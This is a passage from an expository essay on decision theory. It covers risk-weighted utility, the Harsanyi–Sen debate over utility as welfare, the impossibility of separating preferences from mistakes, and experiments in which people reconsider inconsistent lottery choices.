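compared with an expected utility of 0.5. The arithmetic resembles Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting, but Buchak defends it as a reasonable attitude to risk, and someone who holds it need not be misjudging the odds.

*Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* illustrates the difference with Bob, who values each extra dollar equally and knows that a coin is fair, but will pay at most 10 cents for a flip that wins him $1 on heads. In Buchak's theory, his r(½) is 0.1. An analyst who assumed expected utility would conclude that 10 cents has half the utility of $1 for him. If Bob always pays a tenth of the prize for such flips, both explanations fit his choices, but the second requires a utility function of roughly x^0.3.

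Evidence can help us make this choice, unlike the one between u and exp(u). We could ask Bob what he would pay for a coin flip that gives him $2 on heads and $1 on tails. In Buchak's theory, he is sure of the first dollar and gives the second a weight of 0.1, so he should pay $1.10. With the curved utility function, he should pay about $1.44. The redundant question to cautious Ana, about a flip between the museum and the civil service, was the same kind of test.

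Buchak also proves a uniqueness theorem. If a person's preferences meet her axioms, they determine the person's degrees of belief and risk function completely, and the utilities up to positive affine transformation. If the preferences also satisfy independence, the risk function leaves probabilities unchanged and the utilities match those of expected utility theory. An analyst with plenty of answers from the person therefore rarely has to choose between the two theories by taste. With only a few answers, the analyst can report utilities on the condition that the person maximises expected utility. Buchak's utilities for middling outcomes will probably be lower than these if caution explains the answers.

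Even if the analyst assumes a particular theory of choice, a person's choices may fit more than one account of their preferences. When those preferences vary from day to day, the analyst has to infer how often the person holds each set of preferences from how often they pick each lottery. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, shows that the frequencies of the preferences can be recovered uniquely if the person always follows expected utility, or a theory that adds one number for their aversion to disappointment. If the person follows weighted expected utility, which attaches an extra weight to each prize, unique recovery is possible with three prizes but can fail with four or more.

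### Whether the gaps measure strength of preference

The traveller put Bangkok at 3/4 on a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. They may think Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff. Or they may say that going from Amsterdam to Bangkok would be as big an improvement as going from Bangkok to Cardiff, but that they demanded a 3/4 chance of Cardiff because they hate to risk ending up in Amsterdam. In that case they could still satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but their utilities would combine how much better one city is than another with how they feel about risk.

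Franz Alt had already shown in 1936 how to build a scale from judgements about the size of improvements. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) gives a modern version, in which the function is also unique up to positive affine transformation. The traveller therefore has two cardinal scales. One puts Bangkok at 1/2 and the other at 3/4, and changing the unit and zero point cannot turn one into the other.

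In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg warned economists against confusing utilities based on introspection with utilities based on gambles, since he saw no reason why they had to agree. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* treated it as a fallacy to infer that a person cares more about one change than another because the gap in utility is larger.

The dispute intensified because the economist John Harsanyi had used these utilities to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best state of society is the one with the greatest total well-being. He showed that if each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but not the utilitarian interpretation. According to Fleurbaey and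 Mongin (2018), he called the result "primarily a representation theorem". A sum of utilities recovered from gambles is a sum of well-being only if those utilities measure well-being, which the theorem does not show.

John Weymark put this objection into formal terms. If expected utility represents someone's preferences between lotteries, so does any increasing function of it, such as its exponential, which is the probability-weighted geometric mean of exp(u). The preferences alone therefore give no reason to measure gains in well-being by differences in u rather than differences in exp(u). In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still found their proposal inadequate on normative grounds. Broome defends Harsanyi by arguing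 that calling a gain and a loss equal in size can sensibly mean that even chances of the two exactly balance.

Harsanyi never really answered Sen's question. He accused Sen of wanting to make decisions with these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen imagined a critic asking what Sen's own welfare numbers could mean if they did not come from gambles, and replied that they "reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps". Greaves suggests that the two had different standards for when a quantity is meaningful. Harsanyi may have wanted a way to measure it, while Sen was content with introspection.

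Greaves rejects both standards but sides with Harsanyi on different grounds, treating the dispute as one about the meaning of a word. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one particular scale among the many that share the same order. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to make the word precise using gambles, and he did not confuse two things that earlier utilitarians had kept apart.

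Hosoya's theorem supports Harsanyi in a different way. Suppose that society follows Harsanyi's conditions and also counts two changes as equal improvements whenever every individual does. Under some technical assumptions, each person's utilities from gambles must then match their scale of improvements, apart from the choice of unit and zero. Hosoya suspects that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks, since it helps make two unrelated ideas coincide. That seems a better reading than taking the theorem as proof that the distinction between them is unnecessary. In any case, an analyst who has questioned only the traveller cannot apply the theorem, because it requires a society.

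Greaves may well be right about nineteenth-century utilitarians, who seldom explained what scale they had in mind. Her argument has less force against a traveller who says that Bangkok is halfway. An analyst can also check whether such statements are consistent, much as they can with answers about gambles. For example, if Ana thinks the step from the museum to research is as big as the step from the civil service to teaching, she should also think the step from teaching to research is as big as the step from the civil service to the museum. If she can answer many such questions consistently, her answers give the analyst a second scale to compare with the one from her gambles. If she can't, the gambles may provide the only scale, and the analyst can follow Harsanyi as long as they explain what they mean by the size of a gain.

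The choice of scale matters most when nothing is uncertain. If the traveller is deciding between risky bookings, the 3/4 is the right number, whatever explains it. But suppose an airline wants to know how much the traveller loses by going to Bangkok when they had booked Cardiff. Judging by the gambles, the loss is a quarter of the difference in value between Cardiff and Amsterdam, but the traveller puts it at half.

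## Separating preferences from mistakes

Everything the analyst has learned about Ana depends on an assumption about how she chooses, such as that she follows expected utility theory or Buchak's theory. Without such an assumption, even simple behaviour is hard to interpret. If a man loses a game of chess to his niece, he may have wanted to win and played badly, or he may have wanted to lose and chosen his moves accordingly.

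Watching more games would rule out some explanations of the uncle's play. If he takes every piece his niece leaves undefended, he isn't a skilled player trying to lose, because such a player would leave those pieces alone. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no number of games is enough by itself to separate his preferences from his mistakes. They were writing about programs that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any analyst.

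### Any goals fit some way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function R describes the person's goals by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns those goals into a policy, p(R), which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy, and so has nothing left to learn by watching the person.

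Even then, every possible R fits. The analyst can pair it with a planner that ignores R and produces the observed policy whatever the goals are. That planner is absurd, so the natural response is to look for the simplest explanation that fits. Suppose the truth is that the chess player wants to win, looks two moves ahead and overlooks knights. At least four other explanations predict exactly the same moves:

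| What he wants | How he chooses |
| --- | --- |
| To win | Looks two moves ahead and overlooks knights |
| To lose | Makes the moves that such a player would make if he wanted to win |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever he wants |
| To make exactly these moves | Always does what he wants most |
| To avoid making exactly these moves | Always does what he wants least |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits can generate the player's moves, so none can be much simpler than the shortest program that generates the moves alone. The explanations in the last three rows are only slightly longer than that program, so they are among the simplest available.

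The explanation that he wants to lose is about as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs. If −p is the planner that treats any goals as p would treat their opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R). Under this explanation, he captures pieces by mistake and succeeds by luck when he blunders.

The argument has a gap because a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation first. The claim that the true explanation is more complex than the last three is also a conjecture. The paper supports it by pointing out how much detail a full account of someone's biases would need. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

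This is much worse than not knowing the unit and zero of a utility scale, because an analyst who picked the wrong row could help the man lose. The analyst also has no safe way to help him without choosing a row. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, for any plan, there are some goals under which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

### Adding assumptions, or other evidence

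People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One such assumption might be that the chess player can see a checkmate one move away. Then, if he plays it whenever he gets the chance, he does not want to lose. But he might still want nothing, or want only to make the checkmating moves, so the analyst must also assume he cares how the game ends.

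Economists make similar assumptions. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) describes an experiment in which Raj Chetty and colleagues found that shoppers bought much less when price tags included the sales tax. Chetty's team assumed that the shoppers chose well when they could see the full price. The purchases don't prove this, but few people would dispute it.

The assumption that people make only random mistakes is more doubtful. Alice could recover Bob's preferences from his choices because he picked the option he preferred more than half the time. But the chess player overlooks knights every time, so an analyst who assumed his mistakes were random might conclude that he likes losing pieces to knights.

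The other reply is to use evidence besides choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose hand loses to only one possible holding. Her opponent is playing very confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose because he seems so confident. If she were a program, the analyst could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. The analyst would still have to assume that the labels in the code meant what they appeared to mean, and a human brain has no such labels.

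The analyst can also ask her. Her answer is also behaviour, and the theorem applies to it too, because she might be lying or might not know. But it is more plausible that people usually mean what they say about such things than that they play poker well.

### Options a person never considered

Someone who never buys a certain car may dislike it or may never have thought of it. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) shows that purchases cannot distinguish the two. The paper assumes that each consumer has a list of options they consider, picks the best one, and keeps the same list when prices change. Any such population makes the same purchases as another population that considers every option but likes the unlisted ones less than anything on the list. So if a new fuel-efficient car sells badly, an analyst cannot tell from sales alone how much people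 value fuel efficiency.

One measure of welfare, compensating variation, is the same whether a person never buys a product because she hasn't heard of it or because she dislikes it. Compensating variation is the payment that would make a person as well off after a price change as before it. Suppose a hatchback is worth $1,200 more to a buyer than an estate car, after allowing for their prices, and the hatchback's price then rises by $2,000. She switches to the estate, and $1,200 would make up for her loss. She has never heard of a certain electric car, but if she had known about it and disliked it too much ever to buy it, she would have made the same switch and needed the same $1,200.

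Bhattacharya and Martin prove that the distribution of these payments across a population depends only on demand. In the hatchback case, the share of people who need a payment of more than $1,000 is the share who would still choose the hatchback if its price and their incomes both rose by $1,000. These people prefer the hatchback at its old price to any other car plus an extra $1,000 to spend.

The result is useful for working out the effects of a tax, but it measures only what a price change costs a buyer given the cars she considers, which is narrower than what she values. She might have liked the electric car best if she had considered it. An experimenter could learn more with a very large subsidy. If the electric car became so cheap that almost everyone who considered it would buy it, most of the people who still didn't buy it would be those who hadn't considered it.

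The result also fails if people stop considering a product when its price rises, as online shoppers do when they filter by price. Patel studies consumers who all have the same preferences but notice a product only when its price is below a personal limit. Suppose a product is worth $10 to everyone, and half the buyers stop noticing it when its price rises from $4 to $6. Each of them loses $6. An analyst who assumed they stopped buying because they valued it at less than $6 would put each loss at $2 or less. In such cases, Bhattacharya and Martin's formula gives only a lower limit on losses. Finding an upper limit requires knowing roughly how many people began considering fewer products.

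### Keeping only the rankings that never reverse

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without a theory of how people choose. As Patel states it, one option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a student takes whichever of fruit or cake the canteen puts at the front, but never takes a sandwich when either is available. The criterion ranks fruit and cake above the sandwich, but does not rank fruit against cake.

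This answer is honest, but it omits the comparison the canteen manager probably most wanted, because the criterion tends to give no ranking where circumstances change what people choose. If we count naming a price as a choice, it would also fail to rank the two bets for the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study whose prices contradicted their choices.

The rankings the criterion does give can also be wrong. Suppose the canteen also sells soup at the far end of the counter, where the student has never noticed it. She never chooses soup when there is a sandwich, so the criterion ranks the sandwich higher, although she might prefer the soup. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues raised this objection in 2012 using a model of limited attention. A mistake that someone makes every time looks the same as a preference, as with the chess player and the knights.

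An analyst can rank more options by discarding choices that look like mistakes, because fewer of the remaining choices conflict. If the student took cake only on days when she had not seen the fruit, and the analyst left those days out, fruit would rank above cake. But the analyst needs a way to recognise mistakes.

### Risk preferences without risk

One way to recognise a mistake is to use a task in which everyone agrees on the right answer. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) did this for the patterns that economists usually attribute to probability weighting and loss aversion. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes of money. A lottery paid the contents of one box picked at random, while a "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes. For example, 90 boxes with $25 and 10 empty ones make a lottery with a 90% chance of $25, or a mirror that pays $22.50 for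 certain. Valuing that mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

In the main experiment, 184 participants each valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. On average, they undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, and did the reverse with losses. This pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came from attitudes to risk, one would expect people to show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did.

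Hard arithmetic does not seem to explain the patterns, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Among students playing for stakes five times as high, the figures for mirrors fell to 82% and 54%. Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from shortcuts people use when something is hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat the patterns as preferences.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual patterns in lotteries. About 21% of all participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance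 of $25.

Careless answers alone can produce the pattern. Someone who picks a value between $0 and $25 at random will average $12.50. That is too high for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and too low for a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. A person who is careless with lotteries is probably careless with mirrors too, which would explain the correlation.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the median was a poor summary. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean values of mirrors still showed the patterns, and the correlation with lotteries was about as strong as before. The comprehension questions were also meant to teach, so participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and error rates fell by more than half along the way. Oprea argues in *Reply to Data Colada* that carelessness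 was just the kind of behaviour the mirrors were meant to measure.

Both sides accept that many answers in this experiment did not reflect preferences, but they disagree about whether the same is true of earlier experiments. The critics have the better case about the earlier experiments, because incoherent answers were much rarer in them. Still, anyone who uses a long list of choices to value lotteries should check how often the answers are incoherent before interpreting them as attitudes to risk.

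### Three tests for mistakes

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, compared Oprea's approach with two others, using more than 4,000 participants. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew the person's aims and pursued them perfectly would choose differently. An improvable choice can still be sensible, because a shortcut can save enough effort to be worth taking.

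In their main experiment, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 more than the gamble's average payoff half the time, and $1 less the other half. Someone who cared only about averages would therefore take the sure amount 50% of the time, but participants took it about 75% of the time. The researchers asked whether this caution was a mistake, and the three tests gave three answers:

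| Test | Reason to discard a choice | Result for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | The person misdescribes the options | Not a mistake |
| Confidence | The person has little confidence in the choice | Too little caution is the mistake |
| Pattern matching | The same pattern appears in riskless tasks, where it is wrong | A mistake |

For the description test, people filled in the chances and prizes for each option before choosing. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when they did this correctly, compared with 67% when they made an error, so understanding the options did not make them less cautious. But the test misses some mistakes. In riskless tasks, where one option paid more, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described both options correctly.

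In the confidence test, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They took the sure amount 43% of the time when their rating was below 50, and 78% of the time otherwise. If low confidence signals a mistake, this would suggest that gambling was the error. Bernheim and colleagues then asked 600 new participants why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. A person can know that and still be sure the gamble was the right choice. Reasons that implied a possible mistake, such as not understanding the options, were top-rated for only 22% of the risky choices.

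Pattern matching at first supported Oprea. In riskless versions of the tasks, people took the option that looked like the sure amount 64% of the time, although it paid more only half the time. But many had not realised that these tasks were riskless. When people described the options first, those who described a riskless task as risky took that option 71% of the time, and the others 53%. Another version used the same kind of display as Oprea's and included a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. People then took that option 53% of the time in the riskless tasks, but 76% in the risky ones.

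These results also weaken Oprea's defence of the training questions. In the main experiment, people who got comprehension questions wrong were more likely to misdescribe the riskless tasks later, even after receiving corrections. People who made no comprehension errors were slightly more cautious in the risky tasks, whereas they should have been less cautious if inattention caused both patterns.

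None of this proves that caution is a real preference, because a test for mistakes can miss some. But an analyst has little reason to correct for caution in people who understand their options. The description test, despite its gaps, seems the best of the three for deciding which choices to set aside. When someone gives a choice a low confidence rating, the analyst should ask why before discarding it.

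The riskless tasks reveal mistakes only because everyone assumes that people want more money, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Few choices outside the laboratory allow an assumption that is so easy to accept. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever show that someone has the wrong aims. If a person understands everything sugary drinks do to their health and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further facts could correct them. The description test would not separate the two neighbours who smoke either, because the one who wishes she did not want cigarettes can describe their effects as accurately as the one who is content to want them.

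## Asking people to reconsider inconsistent answers

Bernheim and colleagues' three tests all leave the analyst to decide which choices to set aside. The analyst could instead show people where their choices conflict and ask what they want to do about it. They might change a choice, reject the rule that makes the choices conflict, or leave everything as it was.

Leonard Savage once reconsidered his own inconsistent choices. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais gave him a version of the problem about the 100 tickets, and Savage chose gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. When he saw that this broke a rule of his own theory, he switched to gamble 3. Savage concluded that he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, *When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022), but Allais did not think the original choices were a mistake.

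In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make some choices, read arguments for and against five rules of decision theory, and then discuss them with him for about half an hour. Most of their choices obeyed the rules either from the start or after the discussion. But later researchers worried that an experimenter might unintentionally steer people in such a conversation (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020).

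### Arguments for and against independence

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of a conversation. In 1974 they gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary prizes. Anyone who had violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, and anyone who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's choices. When they chose again, the most common pattern was still to violate independence. In a second experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. They found the argument against independence more compelling, yet in Allais's problem most of them made choices that obeyed independence.

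Economists at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real prizes. At first, 60 people violated independence and 87 obeyed it. Of the 60, 32 switched to obeying independence after reading the argument for it, and of the 87, 33 switched to violating it after reading the argument for Allais's choices. So the number of violators rose only from 60 to 61.

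The kind of violation did change. At first, Allais's pattern and its reverse were about equally common, but afterwards 50 of the 61 violators followed Allais's pattern. Nobody had offered an argument for the reverse pattern, and 16 people switched from it to answers consistent with independence, while only two made the opposite switch.

More than half of the 60 people who had violated independence corrected themselves when invited to reconsider, but over a third of the people who had obeyed it also changed their choices when they read a good reason to. If the experimenters had invited only the violators to reconsider, they might have concluded that most violations of independence are mistakes.

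### Asking first which rules people want to obey

Before showing people any conflict, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked them which rules they wanted to follow. They gave 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, 18 rules that used coloured circles to stand for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice determined by the rule or to make that choice themselves. If someone accepted transitivity, for example, and then chose A over B and B over C, they would automatically get A rather than C. Any decision could affect what a participant won, so accepting a bad rule could cost them money.

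Six of the rules were standard axioms, and six were their opposites, such as a rule that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. The other six linked unrelated lotteries, which made the pairs of opposites harder to spot. On average, participants accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Many of these choices came from earlier experiments where people had violated the axioms. Wanting to follow an axiom did not make participants more likely to follow it. When they had accepted an axiom, they violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% when they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

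Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. There were 468 conflicts with standard axioms. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict standing in 37%. The results varied a great deal between axioms:

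| Axiom | Changed choices | Dropped axiom | Left conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency: choose the same way whenever the same question comes up | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: a lottery chosen from three should also win when only one rival remains | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing one shared part of two lotteries with another should not matter | 55% | 0% | 41% |
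| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(In the remaining cases, participants changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still violated the axiom.)

Someone who changes a choice to fit an axiom treats the choice as a mistake, while someone who drops the axiom stands by the choice. It is harder to interpret someone who keeps both. Dominance was the most popular axiom, accepted by 90% of participants, but they left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. It is hard to see why someone would want to follow that axiom and also keep a lottery it rules out, so many of them probably did not understand the conflict or did not want to spend more time on it.

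Some evidence suggests that participants got tired. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. The increase was much clearer in another group, who had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. This group accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

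### Showing the same choice in two ways

Benjamin and colleagues looked for conflicts without stating any rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments that would determine how much they had to live on each year from age 65. Students could pick a safe or a risky investment at 35, and those who took the risky one would face another choice at 50. The survey presented the same plans in seven formats. One showed the odds in two stages, for example, and another multiplied them into a single stage. In one such pair of questions, 25% of students chose a particular plan when they saw two stages and 43% when they saw one.

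The survey then showed students their conflicting answers side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Those who said no could settle on either answer, or change their minds and keep or switch both. The survey also showed them some pairs of answers that already agreed. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and went through the whole procedure again. Across both sessions, these students brought conflicting answers into line 46% of the time, but changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. Most kinds of conflict became much rarer:

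| Kind of conflict | Share of possible conflicts at the start | Share at the end of the second session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage odds and one-stage odds | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| A later choice with and without the earlier one | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| All conflicts between formats | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Preferences that run in a circle | 38.1% | 5.3% |

The exception is students who chose differently at 50 depending on whether they first had to turn down the safe investment at 35. (The paper's introduction gives a different axiom as the exception, but its detailed results suggest it is this one.) Benjamin and colleagues suspected that students were comparing the later payoffs with the safe one they had given up. A simple model of this predicts that they would then take more risks, but about as many students took fewer risks as took more.

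When students kept inconsistent answers, the reason they gave was usually that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices (57% of the time) or that some of the options were equally good (25%). When they revised, they said that they had made a mistake (46%) or picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" (38%). Benjamin and colleagues take this last answer to mean that thinking about the questions helped students understand their own preferences. That may be right, but students could also have given this answer if the questions had created their preferences.

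If students were discovering preferences they already had, their revised choices should be about the same in both sessions. The share of a student's choices that matched between sessions rose from 68.1% before any revisions to 72.2% after all of them. Most students faced different amounts of money the second time, but even among those who faced the same amounts, the share only rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. The procedure removed most of the conflicts within a session, but more than a fifth of the final choices still changed from one month to the next.

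### Deferring to the experimenter, or to the rule

People may revise an answer because an expert has pointed out a conflict and they don't want to look foolish. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite rules partly to check for this, presenting them in the same way as the standard axioms. When participants' choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. With the standard axioms, they changed their choices far more often than they dropped the axiom. If participants had simply been obeying the experimenters, they would have treated both kinds of rule alike.

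The check gave a less reassuring result online. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version about independence with 500 people, of whom 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its opposite, a rule designed to be unattractive. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, and this rate was the same for both rules.

Participants in this version also took a test whose questions had tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36% and 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). If people change their choices because they have understood why independence is a good rule, we would expect better reasoners to do so more often, but they did so less often.

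In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory results one axiom at a time. They found that participants changed their choices to fit a standard axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The test was weak for some other axioms because so few people had accepted their opposites. For example, there were only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency.

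Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. Participants again corrected a larger share of their violations of the axiom (21%) than of the opposite rule (7%), but the figures in the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%. Online, 51% of people accepted the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory. Some people clearly regard these violations as mistakes, but an analyst should not expect most people to correct them, at least online.

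Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who persist in violating independence are rejecting it, but also that people may fail to recognise violations of complicated axioms even when someone points them out. These explanations have opposite implications for an analyst, and either could account for the conflicts that people left unresolved. The Osnabrück experiment provides better evidence that some people reject independence for a reason, because it used arguments about what was at stake in the choices people had actually made.

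Benjamin and colleagues' pairs of matching answers show that people do not change their answers merely because someone asks about them again. But the screens for matching answers did not point out any conflict, so they can't show whether students felt criticised by the screens that did. The wording of those screens may have added to any sense of criticism, because it described students as choosing one option in one question "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues now recommend "and".

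Neither check addresses the possibility that people accept a rule because it is attractively worded. Benjamin and colleagues object that an axiom can look simple and logical in the abstract, while people see the reasons for breaking it, such as wanting to avoid regret, only in particular choices. The opposite rules don't give people a good reason to reject an axiom, and may even make it look better by comparison.

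Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these advantages in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the opposite rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". They also displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what they would have won with the other option. In one pair, the first lottery gave at least as good a chance as the second of winning any given amount or more, but there was a 20% chance that it would pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates regret might choose the second for that reason.

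The 237 participants in Bonn were less enthusiastic about the axioms than those in Ohio. While 83% accepted dominance, only 68% accepted transitivity, 54% consistency and 40% branch independence. All of them could then revise any of their decisions, including people who had rejected an axiom or had never violated it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it. They counted it as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. About 70% of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share fell sharply:

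| Axiom | Intentional, counting everyone | Intentional, counting only those who first accepted the axiom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

(Consistency here means treating two lotteries with the same odds and prizes alike, even if they pay out in different circumstances.)

How the lotteries were displayed seems to have mattered less. Another 112 people saw them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which hides what the other option would have paid. Nobody in this group violated dominance, because the better lottery was easy to see. For the other three axioms, 71% to 87% of the classifiable violations were still intentional.

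Nielsen and Rehbeck's method therefore leaves out the people most likely to have violated an axiom on purpose. But Herweg and colleagues' method probably overcounts them. A participant might turn down a choice assistant because she likes to choose for herself. If she then violated the axiom and was too tired to revise anything, she would count as an intentional violator. The person had changed their mind about the axiom in only 29% of the intentional cases. The first version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), reported the same main results but presented them as a complement to Nielsen and Rehbeck's work. That is a fairer description than the revised version's claim that the results cast doubt on the axioms as standards.

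An analyst questioning one person can avoid several of these problems by mixing conflicting answers with consistent ones, giving the best reason on each side, and asking the person why they want to change or keep an answer.

### Three ways to repair Ana's answers

Even if Ana sincerely wants to be consistent, there is more than one way for her to do it. Her preference for teaching over a coin flip between the museum and the civil service conflicted with her first three answers. Suppose that the analyst shows her all four answers, and she says that her preference for teaching was right and one of the earlier answers was wrong. Here is one possible repair for each answer she might withdraw:

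| Answer she withdraws | Teaching | Museum | Civil service | Flip between museum and civil service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching is as good as a flip between research and sales | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The museum is as good as a flip between research and teaching | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| The civil service is as good as a flip between teaching and sales | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

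Each repair removes the conflict, because teaching now has a higher utility than the flip in every row. Raising teaching's utility to 0.6 also raises the utilities of the museum and civil service jobs, because the two answers Ana keeps define their utilities relative to teaching's.

Now suppose she has to choose between the museum for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of research and a 30% chance of sales. Research still has a utility of 1 and sales a utility of 0, so the gamble has a utility of 0.7. She should take the museum if she raised the utility of teaching or lowered that of the civil service, and the gamble if she lowered that of the museum. An analyst who knew only that her answers had become consistent could not tell her which to choose.

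The analyst also needs to know what value should replace the answer she withdrew. If she withdraws her answer about the museum, any value for the museum below 0.75 removes the conflict, but at 0.72 she should take the museum and at 0.65 the gamble. The analyst can't pick the smallest change that works, because a smaller one always works too. They can find the new value only by asking her the question about the museum again.

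Ana might decide instead that her fourth answer was the mistake, which would restore the original scale and favour the museum. Or she might stand by all four answers because she dislikes having a coin decide her career. If winning any job in a flip is worth 0.05 less to her than accepting it directly, then teaching is at 0.45, the museum at 0.675 and the civil service at 0.175. The flip between the museum and the civil service is then worth 0.375, less than teaching, and all four answers fit. In that case she would have been right to keep her answers, because they only seemed to conflict when the analyst treated a job won in a flip as the same outcome as a job accepted directly.

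People in the experiments can also repair an inconsistency in more than one way. Savage kept gamble 1 and gave up gamble 4, but he could also have satisfied independence by keeping gamble 4 and giving up gamble 1. Nielsen and Rehbeck count both kinds of revision as correcting a mistake, and say their experiment was not designed to show whether revised choices are more or less cautious. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, students who revised moved towards the riskier option on average. Bayle and colleagues noticed that in the original questions about irrelevant alternatives, a single choice between two lotteries could conflict with several choices from sets of three. A participant could remove the conflicts by changing either the single choice or all the others, so they rewrote the questions to give each conflict its own pair of choices.

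The way the analyst presents a conflict can also influence how the person resolves it. If Ana sees only her latest answer next to the number that her earlier answers imply, the latest answer is the easiest to change. It would be better to show her all four answers in a random order.

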